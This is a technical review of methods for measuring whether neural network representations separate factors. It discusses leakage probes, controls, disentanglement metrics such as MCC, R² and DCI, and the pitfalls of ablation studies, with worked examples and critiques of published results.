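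One can fill the gap by assuming either that the true relation between block and factor belongs to the probe's family and the sample is large enough to find it, or that the noise has a known distribution. The second kind of assumption is how we know that no decoder can beat 84 per cent in the noisy example. Without such an assumption, there could always be a leak at a finer scale than the sample resolves. For example, the sixth decimal place of the numbers in a continuous block might be even for round objects and odd for square ones. The block would then determine the shape, but an ordinary probe trained on a few thousand images would have no realistic chance of finding the pattern.

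Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that if a network gives every word in every sentence a slightly different vector, then the vectors for a sentence contain all the information in the sentence, and probing for whether information is present becomes trivial. Likewise, a colour block that differs even minutely between any two images identifies the image, and so also contains information about shape. If we allow unlimited probes and unlimited precision, very few trained networks will have an exclusive block. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a formal account of how easily information can be extracted. For a factorised representation, that means specifying which decoders should be unable to recover the other factors from a block.

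### Training against a probe

Some methods use a probe as an adversary during training: the probe learns to predict the unwanted factor, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The information can remain in the encoding even when the adversary drops to chance. Elazar and Goldberg tested this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). They trained text encoders against adversaries that predicted the writer's attributes, then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers on their output. The new classifiers recovered the attributes well above chance, even in cases where the adversary had fallen to chance during training.

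The result makes sense because an adversary has to adapt to an encoder that changes in response to it, whereas a classifier trained afterwards learns from a fixed encoder and can train for as long as it needs. An adversary's failure to recover information is therefore poor evidence that a later probe would also fail, even one of the same family. A leakage test should always use a new probe trained after the encoder is fixed.

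*Marginal Matching Does Not License Factorized Sampling* found a similar remnant in its handwritten-digit models. Linear probes could still read the digit from the style code about three-quarters of the time, despite a penalty on dependence between latent dimensions. The penalty does not prevent this, because dimensions can be independent of each other and still depend on the digit. For its main model, where the probe was right every time, the paper tested four remedies aimed at the digit itself. Adversarial training worked best, reducing the probe's accuracy to 21 per cent, about twice the chance rate. The other three left it between 37 and 46 per cent. These figures come from single training runs and linear probes, so they give only a lower bound on the leak.

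The same paper proves that comparing the style code's overall distribution with a target cannot show that the code contains no information about the digit. For example, a Gaussian distribution can be divided into ten regions of equal probability, with each region assigned to a different digit. The code's overall distribution is then still exactly Gaussian, even though the code completely determines the digit. The paper presents this as a possibility and does not suggest that trained networks look like this.

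A probe's score can also fall because the code holds less information overall. In the paper's experiment, shrinking the style code of a model trained on small colour photographs reduced the probe's accuracy for object class from 86.9 to 44.0 per cent. The smaller code had less room for both class and style, and the paper warns that part of such a drop may reflect a weaker representation.

### Adding the other block

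A researcher can also test whether adding the wrong block improves a prediction from the right one. Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation* for three models that split a recording into timbre (the quality that distinguishes a piano from a violin) and structure, such as pitch and tempo. They trained one probe on the intended embedding and another on both embeddings joined, and measured entanglement as the absolute difference in performance.

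The clearest leak was in a model called SS-VQ-VAE. Its structure embedding alone predicted the root note correctly 40 per cent of the time, and adding the timbre embedding raised this to about 72 per cent. AFTER leaked in the other direction, with its structure embedding improving instrument recognition. The timbre embedding helped to predict tempo in all three models. Even in TS-DSAE, the most balanced model according to the study, it reduced the tempo error from 0.187 to about 0.013.

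A gain of this kind proves that the added block contains information about the factor, but the absence of a gain is only weak evidence that it does not. In the small example, block A already predicts the shape perfectly, so the gain from adding block B is zero despite the leak. The study's result for instruments in SS-VQ-VAE has the same weakness. Predictions from the timbre embedding alone were right 98.2 per cent of the time, and adding the structure embedding changed this by 0.2 points. The study interprets this as a sign of little leakage into the structure embedding, but accuracy could have risen by at most 1.8 points. Probing the structure embedding directly for the instrument would have been a better test.

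The measure also combines two faults. The gain is large only when the wrong block contains information that the right block lacks, so the score for notes in SS-VQ-VAE partly reflects how poorly its structure embedding represents notes.

Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues also altered recordings and measured how much each embedding changed. They took this approach from Plachouras, Guinot and colleagues (2025), whose *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* found that models with similar probe accuracy can respond very differently to such alterations. For AFTER, adding the timbre embedding changed the accuracy for notes by less than one point, which suggests that it contains hardly any leaked pitch information. But when the researchers shifted a recording's pitch, the cosine similarity between the old and new timbre embeddings was only 0.546, where 1 would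 mean no change in direction. The linear probe may have missed pitch information that the embedding encodes nonlinearly. Shifting the pitch may also have altered the timbre, in which case the embedding should have changed.

### Positive and negative controls

A leakage probe may score near chance because it is broken, or above chance for some reason other than a leak. Experimenters in other fields check for both problems with a positive control, where the effect is known to be present, and a negative control, where it is known to be absent.

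Pan (2026), in *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias in collider inference*, used both kinds on a model that separates Higgs boson decays from background events. The model has a physics block for this task and a nuisance block for five artificial observation conditions. Pan measured leakage with the AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random Higgs event above a random background event, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.961 in a baseline with a single shared representation and 0.593 in the split model's nuisance block. The split model's performance on the physics task was unchanged.

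To check that the probing procedure worked, Pan also trained probes to identify the observation conditions:

| Input to the probe for conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nuisance block, labels shuffled | 0.200 |
| Original embedding, before the split | 0.238 |
| Nuisance block | 0.247 |
| Nuisance block with the correct label appended | 1.000 |

Shuffling the labels gave exactly the one in five accuracy expected by chance, so the procedure does not inflate accuracy. Appending the correct label gave a perfect score, so the probe can learn. Pan ran a similar positive control for the physics probe and checked that the nuisance block still varied in several directions. Pan concluded that neither a weak probe nor an empty block explains the drop in leakage.

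However, the positive control is easy to pass. An appended label is about the most readable form that information can take, and a probe that finds it may still miss a leak in any other form. Logistic regression on block B would pass both of Pan's controls, scoring 100 per cent with the shape appended as an extra number and about 50 per cent with shuffled labels, but it would still score 50 per cent on the real leak. A more demanding control would add a leak of a plausible form and size to a block known to be clean. For example, adding 0.1*a* to a block that holds only *b* would show that logistic regression can't detect this leak. Repeating the test at several strengths would give the smallest leak that the probe can find, which readers need to know to interpret a null result.

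The table also shows that the nuisance block contains little information about the factor it was built to hold. Probe accuracy is 0.247, barely above chance. The original embedding did no better, so it may have had little of this information to pass on. Still, Pan has much stronger evidence that physics information was removed from the nuisance block than that the observation conditions were encoded in it.

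Negative controls need as much thought when the factors depend on each other. In the fruit example, shape alone partly predicts colour. Shuffling the colours of all the fruit destroys that association along with any real leak, so the real probe would beat the control even without a leak. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with probes that predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position. The study therefore added a control that shuffled labels only among states from the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat it. For fruit, the equivalent is to shuffle colours only among fruit of the same shape. A probe that beats this control has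 found information about colour beyond what the shape implies, which is what Almudévar and Ortega's conditional measure is meant to capture.

The comparison with a control also needs an error estimate. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, probed language models for signs that they had trained on particular test questions, and adjusted the results with a baseline estimated from other data. One result looked significant at p = 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for uncertainty in the baseline. In Braun's simulations, a test that kept the fitted probe fixed raised false alarms up to 9 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for one that refitted the probe after every shuffle of the labels. A leakage study should therefore shuffle and refit many times, because a single control run cannot show how much the control varies.

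### Less leakage, same errors

Pan then tested whether reducing leakage made the model more robust. In a second task, which distinguishes jets of particles produced by top quarks from ordinary jets, a split model again had much less physics information in its nuisance block. Pan used the models' scores to estimate how much signal a dataset contained, under detector conditions that the statistical analysis had not allowed for. If the split model was more robust, its estimates should have had smaller errors.

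Lower leakage mostly did not come with a smaller largest error. Across 18 combinations of model, data and random seed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.036. Pan then fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it once on new data with three seeds. The leakage AUC fell by 0.318 to 0.336 each time, but the largest error grew for two of the three seeds, in one case from 0.0134 to 0.0224. Three seeds are too few to say that splitting the representation does harm, and Pan limits the conclusion to this procedure.

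Pan suggests that the two measurements are sensitive to different things. The probe measures how well the physics label can be read from the nuisance block as a whole, while a small shift in the few high-scoring events where signal is concentrated can distort the signal estimate. The physics scores also come from the physics block, and removing physics information from the nuisance block does not by itself make those scores steadier when the detector conditions change.

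## Disentanglement scores on data with known factors

Probing every block for every factor gives a table of accuracies, but many papers report a single number instead. Computing that number requires the true value of every factor for every input, so researchers mostly use simulated variables or rendered images. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 conference papers on nonlinear ICA and the related field of causal representation learning. The most common score was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), used in 25 papers, followed by R² in nine and the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) in two.

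### How the scores work

The MCC looks for a one-to-one match between factors and single coordinates:

1. Compute the absolute correlation between every factor and every coordinate.
2. Pair factors with coordinates, using each at most once, so that the total correlation is as high as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

Scores based on ordinary (Pearson) correlation measure recovery up to the order of the variables and their sign, scale and shift. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) also reports a version with rank correlation, which is unaffected by any stretching that keeps the values in order. That version fits the elementwise definition of recovery, where each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable.

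Linear R² is less strict. The researcher fits a linear regression from all the coordinates to each factor, measures the share of the factor's variance that it explains, and averages over factors. A score of 1 means that a linear map can recover the factors, even if each coordinate mixes all of them. Linear R² would be the right check for the first step in Hua and colleagues' theory, which is recovery up to a rotation, but it could not show that the representation had separated the invariant and changing blocks.

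The DCI scores come from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*. They compare a representation with an ideal in which each factor has one coordinate to itself, up to order and scale:

1. Standardise the coordinates and train a regressor to predict each factor from all of them.
2. Record the importance R_ij of coordinate *i* for predicting factor *j*. In a linear regression this is the absolute value of the weight.
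3. For disentanglement, turn each coordinate's importances into proportions that sum to 1 and compute D_i = 1 − H_i. Here H_i is the entropy of the proportions, with the number of factors as the base of the logarithm. D_i is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score is an average of the D_i, weighted by each coordinate's total importance.
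4. For completeness, do the same for each factor across the coordinates. The score is 1 if each factor depends on a single coordinate.
5. For informativeness, report the prediction error. (Some papers report R² here instead, so that higher is better.)

Disentanglement alone therefore requires only that each coordinate encode at most one factor. A paper needs all three scores to claim the full one-to-one match.

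### Scoring the small example

In the leaky model, block A is the shape *a* and block B is *b* + 0.1*a*, where *b* is the colour. The correlation between *a* and A is 1. B has variance 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, so its correlation with *b* is 1/√1.01, or about 0.995. The MCC is the average of the two correlations, about 0.998. Linear R² is exactly 1, because *a* = A and *b* = B − 0.1A.

For DCI with an ordinary unpenalised regression, standardising B means dividing it by √1.01 ≈ 1.005, which raises its weight by the same factor:

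| | Weight for shape | Weight for colour | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| Block B | 0 | 1.005 | 1 |

The proportions for A are 1/1.1 = 0.909 and 0.1/1.1 = 0.091, with an entropy of 0.44, so D_A = 0.56. A accounts for 1.1 of the total importance of 2.105, or 52.3 per cent. The overall score is 0.523 × 0.56 + 0.477 × 1 ≈ 0.77.

DCI detects a problem but attributes it to the wrong block. Block A contains no information about colour, but it gets a weight in the colour regression because the regression uses it to subtract the stray shape signal from block B. Block B, which has the leak, scores a perfect 1. An importance describes how a regressor uses a coordinate when all the others are available, which can differ from what the coordinate contains. A sufficiently flexible probe trained on block B alone would detect the leak there.

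The score of 0.77 also depends on the regressor. Eastwood and Williams used the lasso, a linear regression that penalises large weights, and random forests, which average many decision trees. With the lasso, any penalty above about 0.09 (if the loss is half the mean squared error) sets A's weight for colour to zero, and the leaky model scores 1. It also scores 1 with a decision tree, because one split on B determines the colour and one split on A determines the shape.

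The other models from the theory section show how far the scores can disagree:

| Representation | MCC | Linear R² | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: *a*, *b* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky: *a*, *b* + 0.1*a* | 0.998 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Product: *a*, *ab* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated Gaussians: 0.8*z*₁ + 0.6*z*₂, −0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂ | 0.80 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

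The DCI columns use unpenalised linear weights. The product model scores perfectly on disentanglement and completeness because a linear regression can't predict colour from it. Both weights for colour are zero, so colour drops out of the weighted averages, and only R² and the MCC show the failure. The rotated pair has a perfect R², a fairly good MCC and a DCI disentanglement close to zero.

### Testing the metrics on hand-built encoders

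Joshi and colleagues studied such disagreements systematically. They defined encoders by formula instead of training them, so they knew exactly how each one treated the factors and could attribute any score that did not fit to the metric. Some encoders rescaled each factor, others mixed factors linearly, dropped them, or spread them over extra coordinates, and one produced random numbers.

**Correlated factors.** In one of their worked examples, an encoder mixes two factors into *z*₁ + ε*z*₂ and ε*z*₁ + *z*₂, with ε between 0 and 1. If the factors have unit variance and correlation ρ, each coordinate has the following correlation with its matched factor:

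r = (1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With ε = 0.5, the MCC is 0.89 for independent factors, 0.97 for ρ = 0.75 and 0.99 for ρ = 0.95, although the encoder is the same in all three cases. The MCC rises because the factors become more alike, so mixing them has less effect on how well each latent correlates with its factor. Joshi and colleagues prove that the MCC approaches 1 as the correlation between the factors becomes perfect, and they find that the bias grows with the number of factors.

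DCI disentanglement has the opposite weakness. The same encoder scores 0.08 with linear weights at every value of ρ. This low score correctly indicates mixing, but it is hard to distinguish from the score of a code with no useful structure. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it does not change with the correlation. It is constant here because every invertible linear mixture gets a perfect score, so a paper that follows this advice should claim only linear recovery.

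**Lost factors.** An encoder that keeps one of ten independent factors and discards the rest still has an MCC of 1, because the MCC averages only over matched pairs. R² correctly falls to about 0.1. Joshi and colleagues prove that DCI disentanglement tends to 1 as the sample grows, even when the encoder discards nine factors, for the same reason that the product model scored 1.

Their own experiment does not quite agree with the proof, since DCI disentanglement fell steadily as they dropped factors. This is possibly because the proof assumes importances near zero for a factor that nothing predicts, whereas common decision-tree software rescales each factor's importances to sum to 1, even for a lost factor. If so, whether DCI disentanglement reflects a missing factor depends on how the software scales importances. Either way, papers should report informativeness alongside disentanglement.

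A harder case is when physical laws tie the factors together, as in an electrical circuit. Resistance depends on temperature, R = R₀(1 + αT), and voltage is current times resistance, V = IR. A dataset might list temperature, resistance, current and voltage as four factors, but only two can vary freely. The MCC is 1 both for a code that stores only temperature and current, which loses nothing, and for one that stores only temperature and resistance, which loses the current.

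R² does better, because a regressor can compute the resistance from the temperature. But in the experiments, even a non-linear regressor failed to learn relations that involve two factors, such as the one for voltage, so a lossless code scored lower, as if it had lost information. A regressor that learned to multiply would not have this problem. DCI can also penalise a perfect code that gives each of the four quantities its own coordinate. Resistance predicts temperature as well as temperature itself does, so a flexible regressor may divide the importance between the two coordinates.

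Blocks usually have several coordinates, which the MCC handles badly. If a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, for example, the two together determine the angle, but the MCC can match the angle with only one of them. As Joshi and colleagues spread each factor over more coordinates, from two to ten, the MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65, although every factor stayed fully recoverable and no coordinate mixed factors. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 in this test. But for a linearly mixed code, it rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 coordinates per factor to 0.80 with ten, so widening an entangled representation can raise its score.

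The last encoder ignored its input and produced random codes. Its MCC should have been near zero, but it was about 0.3 with ten samples per coordinate, 0.83 with two and 0.95 with one. This happens because MCC is calculated from the best match between coordinates and factors, and in a small sample some random coordinate will correlate with any factor by chance. R² on held-out data stayed near zero throughout, while DCI disentanglement was moderately inflated.

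Joshi and colleagues call the MCC unreliable when the number of coordinates *m* is more than a tenth of the number of samples *n*. Their formula for the expected score of a random code, roughly √(2 ln *m* / *n*), suggests that reliability depends on more than this ratio. It gives 0.48 for ten coordinates and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 samples, although the ratio is the same. They also recommend scoring a random code with the same numbers of coordinates, factors and samples and reporting the result alongside the real score, which is safer than relying on the ratio.

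An untrained network is a useful second baseline. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) scored a randomly initialised network with 1,000 output coordinates on the FactorVAE metric, in which a classifier guesses which factor the researcher held fixed across a batch of images. The network scored 61.4, close to many trained models with ten coordinates. Unlike random numbers, its output depends on the image, so it gave the classifier some information about the factors. But the network was never trained, so its score can't be evidence that training separated the factors.

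The hand-built encoders show that each failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in trained networks. The study also leaves out discrete factors, such as the shape and colour in the small example.

### What separation means when factors are dependent

A score that expects blocks to share no information will mark down even a clean representation of dependent factors, such as the shape and colour of fruit. Almudévar and Ortega propose two measures that avoid this. A block is minimal if it contains information only about its own factor, and sufficient if it contains all the information about that factor that the input provides. With Z for the block, Y for its factor and X for the input, they score the two properties as:

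minimality = I(Z; Y) / I(Z; X)

sufficiency = I(Z; Y) / I(Y; X)

Minimality is the information a block holds about its own factor, divided by all the information it holds about the input. A block for a fruit's shape is minimal if shape alone determines its contents, even though shape is informative about colour. Recording unlabelled nuisances, such as shadows, lowers the score because the denominator includes them.

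In the small example, these measures show that the leak is in block B. Block A holds one bit, all of it about shape, so its minimality is 1. Block B takes four equally likely values and therefore holds two bits. Only one of them is about colour, so its minimality is 0.5. Both blocks are fully sufficient.

Almudévar and Ortega estimate the information by sorting each coordinate's values into bins, and the number of bins affects the result here. Ten equal bins between −1.1 and +1.1 would put 0.9 and 1.1 together, so block B would appear to hold one bit and score 1. They use twenty bins, which separate the two values. The number of bins made little difference in their simulations, but none of them had a leak this fine. Minimality also doesn't measure how strong a leak is. A leak of 0.001*a* would still give 0.5 with fine enough bins, although hardly any reader would respond to it. Almudévar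 and Ortega acknowledge that the method does not extend to large blocks, because the number of bins needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They tested the measures on 36 encoders for each of three image datasets, at several levels of dependence between factors. Minimality correlated consistently with a score for how little each coordinate moves when other factors change, while most established metrics correlated weakly or negatively with that score. Sufficiency was the most consistent predictor of how accurately a classifier could read a factor from a single coordinate. This second result is less impressive because sufficiency itself measures how well one coordinate determines a factor.

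Joshi and colleagues want a metric's score to depend only on the encoder, so they count any change in the score with the correlation between factors as an error. Almudévar and Ortega instead want the score of a mixed encoder to rise as the factors become more dependent, because more of the information in each block is then about that block's own factor. In the small example, if shape and colour have the same sign in 90 per cent of objects, the minimality of block B rises from 0.5 to 0.68 with no change to the encoder.

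Minimality describes how much stray information a block carries in a particular population of inputs. If shape and colour always agreed, block B would be perfectly minimal, because colour would already imply the leaked information. The leak would matter again once the network received objects with new combinations of shape and colour. A claim about what the encoder does with any input therefore needs data in which the factors vary separately.

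Researchers can use a simulator to produce such data for testing even if the training data are correlated. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) does this and finds a trade-off. Methods that forced parts of the representation to be independent during training had little redundancy but predicted the factors less accurately, because they had discarded real information along with the correlation. Methods without that constraint kept the information but were more redundant. A study that reported only one of these measures would therefore rank the methods differently depending on which one it used.

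### Reading a high score, a low score and a difference

A high score is evidence of the kind of match that the metric targets, on the data tested, provided a random code of the same size scores much lower. Even a perfect score does not rule out a leak. The leaky model scores exactly 1 on linear R², and also on DCI disentanglement when the regressor is a decision tree. In the small example, the MCC would still be 0.95 with a leak half as strong as the colour signal. An MCC of exactly 1 would mean that each matched coordinate is a linear function of its factor on those data, but unmatched coordinates could still contain anything. Because the MCC averages over factors, it can also be high when one factor is badly mixed and many others are clean, so papers should report the score for each factor.

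A model can score low even when it has the intended factorisation. Suppose one block encodes an object's horizontal and vertical position in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, and another encodes its colour. The blocks are perfectly separate, but the MCC and DCI penalise the mixing inside the first block. Wanaskar and colleagues claim separation between blocks, not between coordinates, so a low score of this kind would not count against their claim. Low scores can also come from a regressor that is too simple or from factors that depend on each other. A low R² on held-out data is the easiest to interpret, because it means that the regressor used could not recover the factors from the representation, however the coordinates are arranged.

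Two scores can be meaningfully compared only if the regressor, data, sample size and number of coordinates are the same for both. Eastwood and Williams compared an ordinary variational autoencoder with a β-VAE, a variant intended to disentangle, on images of a teapot. With the lasso as the regressor, DCI disentanglement was 0.67 for the ordinary model and 0.66 for the β-VAE. With random forests, it was 0.86 and 0.90. Switching from the lasso to random forests raised each score by about 0.2, far more than the gap between the models, and changed which model scored higher.

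The difference also has to be large compared with the variation between training runs. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) reports a DCI score of 0.837 ± 0.105 with independent factors and 0.798 ± 0.082 after correlating one pair, over three random seeds. The paper calls this a slight drop and concludes that the method is robust. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of the difference is about 0.08, twice the size of the drop, so the results are compatible with no drop or with a drop of 0.2. A training ablation such as GDLAM's needs the same check before a fall in the score is evidence about the part removed. Even a reliable difference in these scores doesn't show whether changing a block changes the output as intended. Testing that requires an intervention.

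## Retraining without the component meant to separate the factors

Researchers who design a component to separate factors usually justify it with a training ablation, in which they retrain the model without the component. If the full model separates the factors better than the retrained one, they credit the component.

Let L₁ be the leakage in the full model and L₀ the leakage in the model without the component. The ablation estimates L₀ − L₁. A difference of 0.1 could mean that the component reduced leakage from 0.1 to zero, or from 0.9 to 0.8. Percentages are also ambiguous, since a component that halves leakage may have reduced it from 0.8 to 0.4. A well-run ablation therefore supports the claim that the component changes the measured separation for this architecture, with these data and settings, but it doesn't establish how much leakage remains in the full model, which is L₁.

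Many papers report neither L₀ nor L₁. Instead, they compare the two models' task performance and treat better performance as a sign of better separation.

### A disentangler that helps and still leaks

*FlowComposer* reports both task performance and leakage for the disentanglers in Troika, an earlier model that recognises attribute-object pairs, such as "green apple", including pairs that never occurred in training. Troika takes image features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and sends them to three branches, one each for the attribute, the object and the whole pair. The disentanglers give the attribute and object branches their own versions of the features. Each branch then compares its features with text embeddings of the possible labels.

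To test the disentanglers, the study retrained Troika without them, using the same backbone and training protocol. The performance measure was the best harmonic mean of accuracy on familiar pairs and accuracy on new ones. To test for leakage in the version with disentanglers, the study used the features of each branch to predict the other branch's label:

| Dataset | Performance with disentanglers | Performance without | Object from attribute branch (random) | Attribute from object branch (random) |
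|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States (everyday objects) | 39.2 | 36.8 | 3.87% (0.47%) | 6.30% (1.13%) |
| UT-Zappos (shoes) | 55.4 | 51.4 | 14.9% (8.14%) | 7.69% (5.74%) |
| C-GQA (varied scenes) | 29.7 | 28.0 | 2.36% (0.05%) | 2.12% (0.25%) |

The disentanglers help Troika recognise pairs. Removing them lowered performance on all three datasets. The study reports no spread for the version without them, but Troika's performance had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.5 points across five seeds. The drops are at least eight times as large, so seed variation is unlikely to explain them.

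The disentanglers do not make *FlowComposer*'s branches exclusive. Most of the cross-branch accuracies are several times the random figure. The narrowest margin is for shoe attributes, where accuracy is 7.69 per cent, only slightly above the 6.25 per cent that uniform guessing among 16 attributes would average. *FlowComposer* states that leakage stays far above random with or without the disentanglers, but gives figures only for the version with them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the disentanglers reduced leakage, left it unchanged or increased it.

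The leakage figures are also rough, and could be too low or too high. The study compared the features directly with the text embeddings instead of training a probe, which might find more leakage. But attributes and objects also depend on each other in these data. The training set of MIT-States contains only 1,262 of the 28,175 possible pairs, so even if a branch encoded only "ripe", one could predict "fruit" from it more often than chance. A fairer baseline would be the accuracy of predicting the object from the true attribute, similar to the idea behind Almudévar and Ortega's conditional measure.

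On C-GQA, the attribute branch also captures the attribute poorly. It identifies the attribute 3.64 per cent of the time, compared with 9.72 per cent for the branch for the whole pair. The study suggests that a disentangler can suppress useful information along with the information it is supposed to remove.

Troika can perform better even if leakage persists, because it only has to rank the right pair first. Leakage might even help. *FlowComposer* adds networks that move image features towards the matching text embeddings, and also trains them on features leaked from the other branches. Before the study added its other main component, a module that combines the attribute and object information, training on leaked features raised performance from 39.4 to 40.3 on MIT-States and from 55.1 to 56.3 on UT-Zappos. Performance therefore cannot serve as a measure of separation, since it improved when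 Troika had disentanglers and again when the researchers used what the disentanglers had failed to separate.

### What the two models must share

The difference between the two models shows the component's effect only if the models are otherwise alike. They should train on the same inputs for the same time, and researchers should evaluate them with the same metric and fresh probes of the same kind. This is harder when the component uses extra information. For example, a loss that makes one block agree within matched pairs gives the network information about which inputs match. If the model trained without this loss also sees fewer images, the ablation mixes the effects of the loss and the missing data.

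Removing a module usually removes trainable parameters. In Troika, removing the disentanglers also stops each branch from adapting the image features to its own task. Performance could fall for that reason whether or not the adaptation separated attributes from objects. A useful control would replace the disentanglers with one shared module of the same total size.

As a control, *FlowComposer* trains a network of the same size and architecture as its own to predict the text embedding directly, without the training objective proposed as the source of the gain. On UT-Zappos this network scored 55.2, about the same as plain Troika at 55.4. The full method reached 58.6, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain.

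Researchers can also overcorrect for the capacity lost when they remove a component. *DiLA* removes the content path from the video model, which has separate paths for structure and content. To compensate, the study enlarges the structure representation from 32 to 128 numbers per image patch, which gives the ablated model 646 million trainable parameters, compared with 123 million for the full model. The ablated model still generates worse video, and the study argues that greater capacity cannot explain the full model's advantage.

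That is correct, but enlarging the model introduces other differences. The larger model may need more training, which matters because one of the study's comparisons measures prediction error after 10,000 iterations. The code for actions also stayed at 256 numbers, although it had to account for changes in a structure representation four times as large. Testing ablated models both smaller and larger than the original would show how much the result depends on size.

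Researchers often tune hyperparameters for the full model and then reuse them for the ablated one. If those hyperparameters don't suit the ablated model, some of the drop in its score reflects poor tuning. A fair comparison gives both models the same number of tuning attempts.

*DiLA* retrained the full model with two other sets of loss weights, and the prediction error after 10,000 iterations was 0.222 and 0.218, compared with 0.216 for the original weights. Without the content path, the error was 0.249. This much larger change makes sensitivity to the loss weights a less likely explanation for the gap, although the study did not retune the ablated model in this check. Prediction error also does not measure how well the factors are separated.

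### Seeds and settings can matter as much as the method

A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights, so two runs of the same model with different seeds can produce different representations. An ablation that compares one run with the component and one run without it therefore cannot separate the effect of the component from the effect of the seed.

In the classic study, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods for learning disentangled representations, each of which adds a different penalty to a variational autoencoder. They trained each method with six penalty strengths and 50 seeds on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture, optimiser and batch size. The seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the method. Researchers who trained each method once, at one strength, could have ranked the methods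 in almost any order.

These were variational autoencoders trained on simple images, so the result may not apply to newer models, although similar problems can arise in current work. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that summarises an image as a set of vectors called factor tokens. A second network uses the tokens to turn random noise into the image, predicting at each step how the noisy image should change. The model divides this predicted change among the tokens, and a separation loss penalises overlap between their shares.

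The following table gives DCI disentanglement, which is high when each coordinate matters for predicting only one factor:

| Version | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D-toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, 20 tokens | 0.487 ± 0.034 | 0.977 ± 0.032 | 0.710 ± 0.022 |
| Without the separation loss | 0.448 ± 0.046 | 0.946 ± 0.021 | 0.637 ± 0.041 |
| Different link between tokens and network | 0.308 ± 0.084 | 0.684 ± 0.040 | 0.440 ± 0.040 |
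| Full model, 30 tokens | 0.582 ± 0.040 | 0.946 ± 0.037 | 0.757 ± 0.045 |

The largest drop on Shapes3D, from 0.977 to 0.684, came from replacing cross-attention, which lets each part of the image draw on individual tokens, with a different way of feeding the tokens into the network. This is good evidence that cross-attention matters. Removing the separation loss lowered the score by only 0.031.

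The ± figures are standard deviations, so with *n* runs of each version, the standard error of that smaller difference is √(0.032² + 0.021²)/√*n*, or about 0.038/√*n*. The difference would be twice its standard error with about seven runs of each version. The fall of 0.073 on MPI3D-toy is larger relative to the variation and gives better support for the loss.

The number of tokens matters about as much as the separation loss. With 30 tokens instead of 20, the score on Shapes3D falls to 0.946, the same as without the loss. On Cars3D, the score rises by 0.095, more than twice the gain from the loss. If the full model had used 30 tokens and the ablated one 20, the paper would have attributed a much larger improvement on Cars3D to the loss.

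The way the loss works also limits what the ablation can show. Each token's share is the same predicted movement, multiplied at every location by a weight between 0 and 1. Two shares have zero overlap only if their tokens never contribute to movement at the same location. The loss therefore separates the regions that tokens act on, but does not directly stop a token from encoding several factors. An object's shape and colour occupy much of the same region, so there is no obvious reason why separating regions should separate them. Chi and colleagues have evidence that the loss tends to raise DCI disentanglement, but the ablation does not explain why.

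Researchers can also test what a component does by training with and without it from several random seeds and checking whether the runs learn the same features. In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) trained normalising flows, which are invertible networks that convert images into independent Gaussian variables and back. They added a penalty that encourages different variables to change the image in perpendicular directions. On photographs of faces, up to 150 features recurred across seeds with the penalty, and none did without it.

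This fits the theory, since a plain flow can fit the data equally well under any rotation of its Gaussian variables. The penalty seems to favour some rotations over others. Galperin and Köthe distinguish features that recur across training runs from features that match the true causes of the data, and they aim only for the first. Recurrence doesn't establish a match, because every run could learn the same wrong features.

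### Removing several components, one at a time

Papers often list the effect of removing each component in turn. *GDLAM* does this for its model of robot and human actions, whose code has four groups. The study measures leakage as the average response of the other groups when the researchers disturb one. It also estimates how much information the whole code contains about the true action:

| Change to the model | DCI | Leakage | Information about the action (bits) |
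|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| No mutual-exclusivity loss | 0.61 | 0.19 | 1.14 |
| No loss separating static from moving content | 0.64 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| No loss limiting the image area of each group | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.17 |
| No loss limiting the activity of each group | 0.72 | 0.13 | 1.18 |
| One bottleneck shared by all groups | 0.57 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Gates between groups and image not closed at the start | 0.66 | 0.16 | 1.16 |

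The last column is a useful control because a component could reduce leakage simply by removing information from the code. Here the full model has the least leakage and the most information about the action, though some leakage remains. Predicting each group from the others also gave an R² of 0.14 for the full model, so the groups still share some information.

The ablation shows that each component helps when the other five are present, but not how much it would achieve alone. Removing the mutual-exclusivity loss lowers the DCI score by 0.27, but this is not the component's separate share of the score. The six falls in the table add up to 1.38, which is more than the full model's entire score. The components must therefore depend on each other, so removing one also weakens the effect of the rest.

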